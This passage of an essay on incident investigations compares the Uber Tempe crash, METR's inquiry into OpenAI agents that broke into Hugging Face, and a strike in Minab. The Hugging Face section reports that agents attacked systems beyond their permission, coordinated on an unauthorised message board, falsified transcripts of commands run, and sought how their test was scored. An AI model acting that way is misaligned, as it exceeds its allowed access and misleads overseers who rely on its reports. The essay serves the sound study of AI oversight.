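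Someone who read only the table of labels would probably blame the recognition software. The board instead gave the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It then listed contributing causes inside the company:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
- ineffective oversight of the people supervising the cars;
- no adequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

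The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross where she did.

No log of the car's decisions could have shown Uber's failings. The log recorded that the software suppressed braking for a second, but investigators had to learn the reason from Uber, which had added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. Uber and Volvo had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software drove. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. To judge choices like these, investigators needed Uber's policies, training records and explanations.

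Volvo later simulated what its disabled systems would have done. In 17 of 20 variations the car missed the woman, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are weaker evidence than the log, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo was testing its own product. Still, they support the board's finding that switching the systems off removed a layer of protection.

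The board does not assign legal blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages from the accident. An injured person's lawyer can use the table to learn what to ask for, but must obtain the underlying evidence and have an expert explain it to the court.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that the company OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a library of AI models. An agent here is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step on its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

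OpenAI gave the researchers two main sets of records. One came from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, where roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI employees. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

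The outsiders also couldn't replay the decisions. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted after the incident. That is understandable as a safety measure, but it meant the outsiders had only records of the model's actions and couldn't test how it would have acted if one thing had been different.

Much of the work was matching each message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because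 many transcripts had gaps, the set captured a bit over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 is only just large enough to support the first figure, since even with no failures the researchers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was at least about 97%.

The second and third visits mattered because the researchers at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents knew about the attack and stayed out of it. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The fuller data let METR estimate that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

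Three people could not read all this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They delegated most of the reading to other AI agents, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and METR says the job would have been impossible in the time without them. One agent missed a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, so they were not fully independent of the agents under investigation. METR did not catch the analysts lying, but says it could not rule that out.

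Several questions remained open:

- **Whether the transcripts were accurate.** In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had made the record show something other than the command that really ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It could not exclude better-hidden ones.
- Nobody could be sure that no agent had deleted or edited messages on the board. METR thought this unlikely.
- A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12, and METR does not know why.
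- METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, and were less interested in stealing answers. This relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not be faithful. The messages they sent and the tasks they assigned each other point the same way, so the conclusion does not depend on the reasoning alone.

Under the agreed scope, METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. In Tempe, similar questions led the board to examine the company's safety culture. Readers can therefore learn a lot from METR's report about what the agents did, but very little about why OpenAI was in a position to let them do it.

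OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

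### The school in Minab

A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in early 2026 has become part of the debate over AI targeting. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a September 16 congressional hearing said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Her article links to a March Military Times story on how the strike had raised doubts about the Pentagon's push for AI targeting.

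AI's role in the strike should count as unknown until an official finding or a released record settles the matter, and it may have had none. General warnings about AI-supported decisions and suspicion about a program do not establish how anyone chose this target. It is unclear which decision records exist, who has asked for them, and whether anyone outside the military has seen them.

The site itself is unlikely to answer the question. An analyst might have copied an old entry from a map, a program might have recommended the building, or a weapon might have missed something else. All three could leave the same crater. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to ask for:

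- the target's entry in the planning system, with the source and date of each piece of information about the building;
- a record of whether software proposed the target, ranked it, or only displayed what people had entered, and which version did so;
- what the approving officer saw, and for how long;
- any warning or contrary information in the system at that moment;
- the coordinates loaded into the weapon, and the place where it landed.

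The third item is easy to overlook. An entry with a name and a time would prove that a person approved the strike, but not that she checked anything first. If the witnesses at the hearing are right that approval alone is not enough, the file would need to contain more than approvals.

### Who held the records

| Case | Who controlled the records | Who could read them | Missing link that mattered most |
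|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655 | The US military; Iran for the airliner and its passengers | Navy engineers, and Fogarty's team with their help | What the system took the object to be: a reused track number may have tied the captain's question to the wrong aircraft |
| Tempe | Uber, with a partial second set from Volvo | The NTSB, using Uber's playback | Settings and human orders: the log showed delayed braking but not the company's reasons for it |
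| Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR for six days, largely through AI agents | Action carried out: some transcripts showed commands that had not run |
| Minab | Not publicly established | Not publicly established | Unknown; the first to seek are the source of the target and what the approving officer saw |

In the first three cases, the organisation under investigation held the main records, and investigators relied on its help or its own specialists to read them. The investigators' powers differed much more. The NTSB has a mandate from Congress and publishes its own findings, including criticism of a company's management. METR worked by agreement on seven questions, one of which it added at OpenAI's request.

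A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for investigators to have access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary for serious incidents. METR's own proposal is milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

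The reader has the stronger case on scope and publication, since a company that can exclude its own safeguards from an inquiry will be tempted to do so. But investigators with legal powers still depend on the maker. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB needed Uber's playback, and a board with the same powers at OpenAI would still have had to make sense of 1,300 enormous transcripts. METR's voluntary arrangement also had the advantage of speed. Its researchers arrived about two weeks after the attack ended, while the Tempe report took 20 months.

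Investigators could reduce this dependence in all three cases because someone else had kept a record. USS Sides had tracked the same airliner, Volvo's modules had recorded the same car, and Hugging Face's account of when it cut off the agents matched their transcripts. Each let outsiders check part of the story without relying on the main owner's word. The investigator of the invented boat should ask on the first morning who else might have recorded the harbour, because a marina's security camera may overwrite its footage within days and the camera's owner has no reason to know that anyone needs it.
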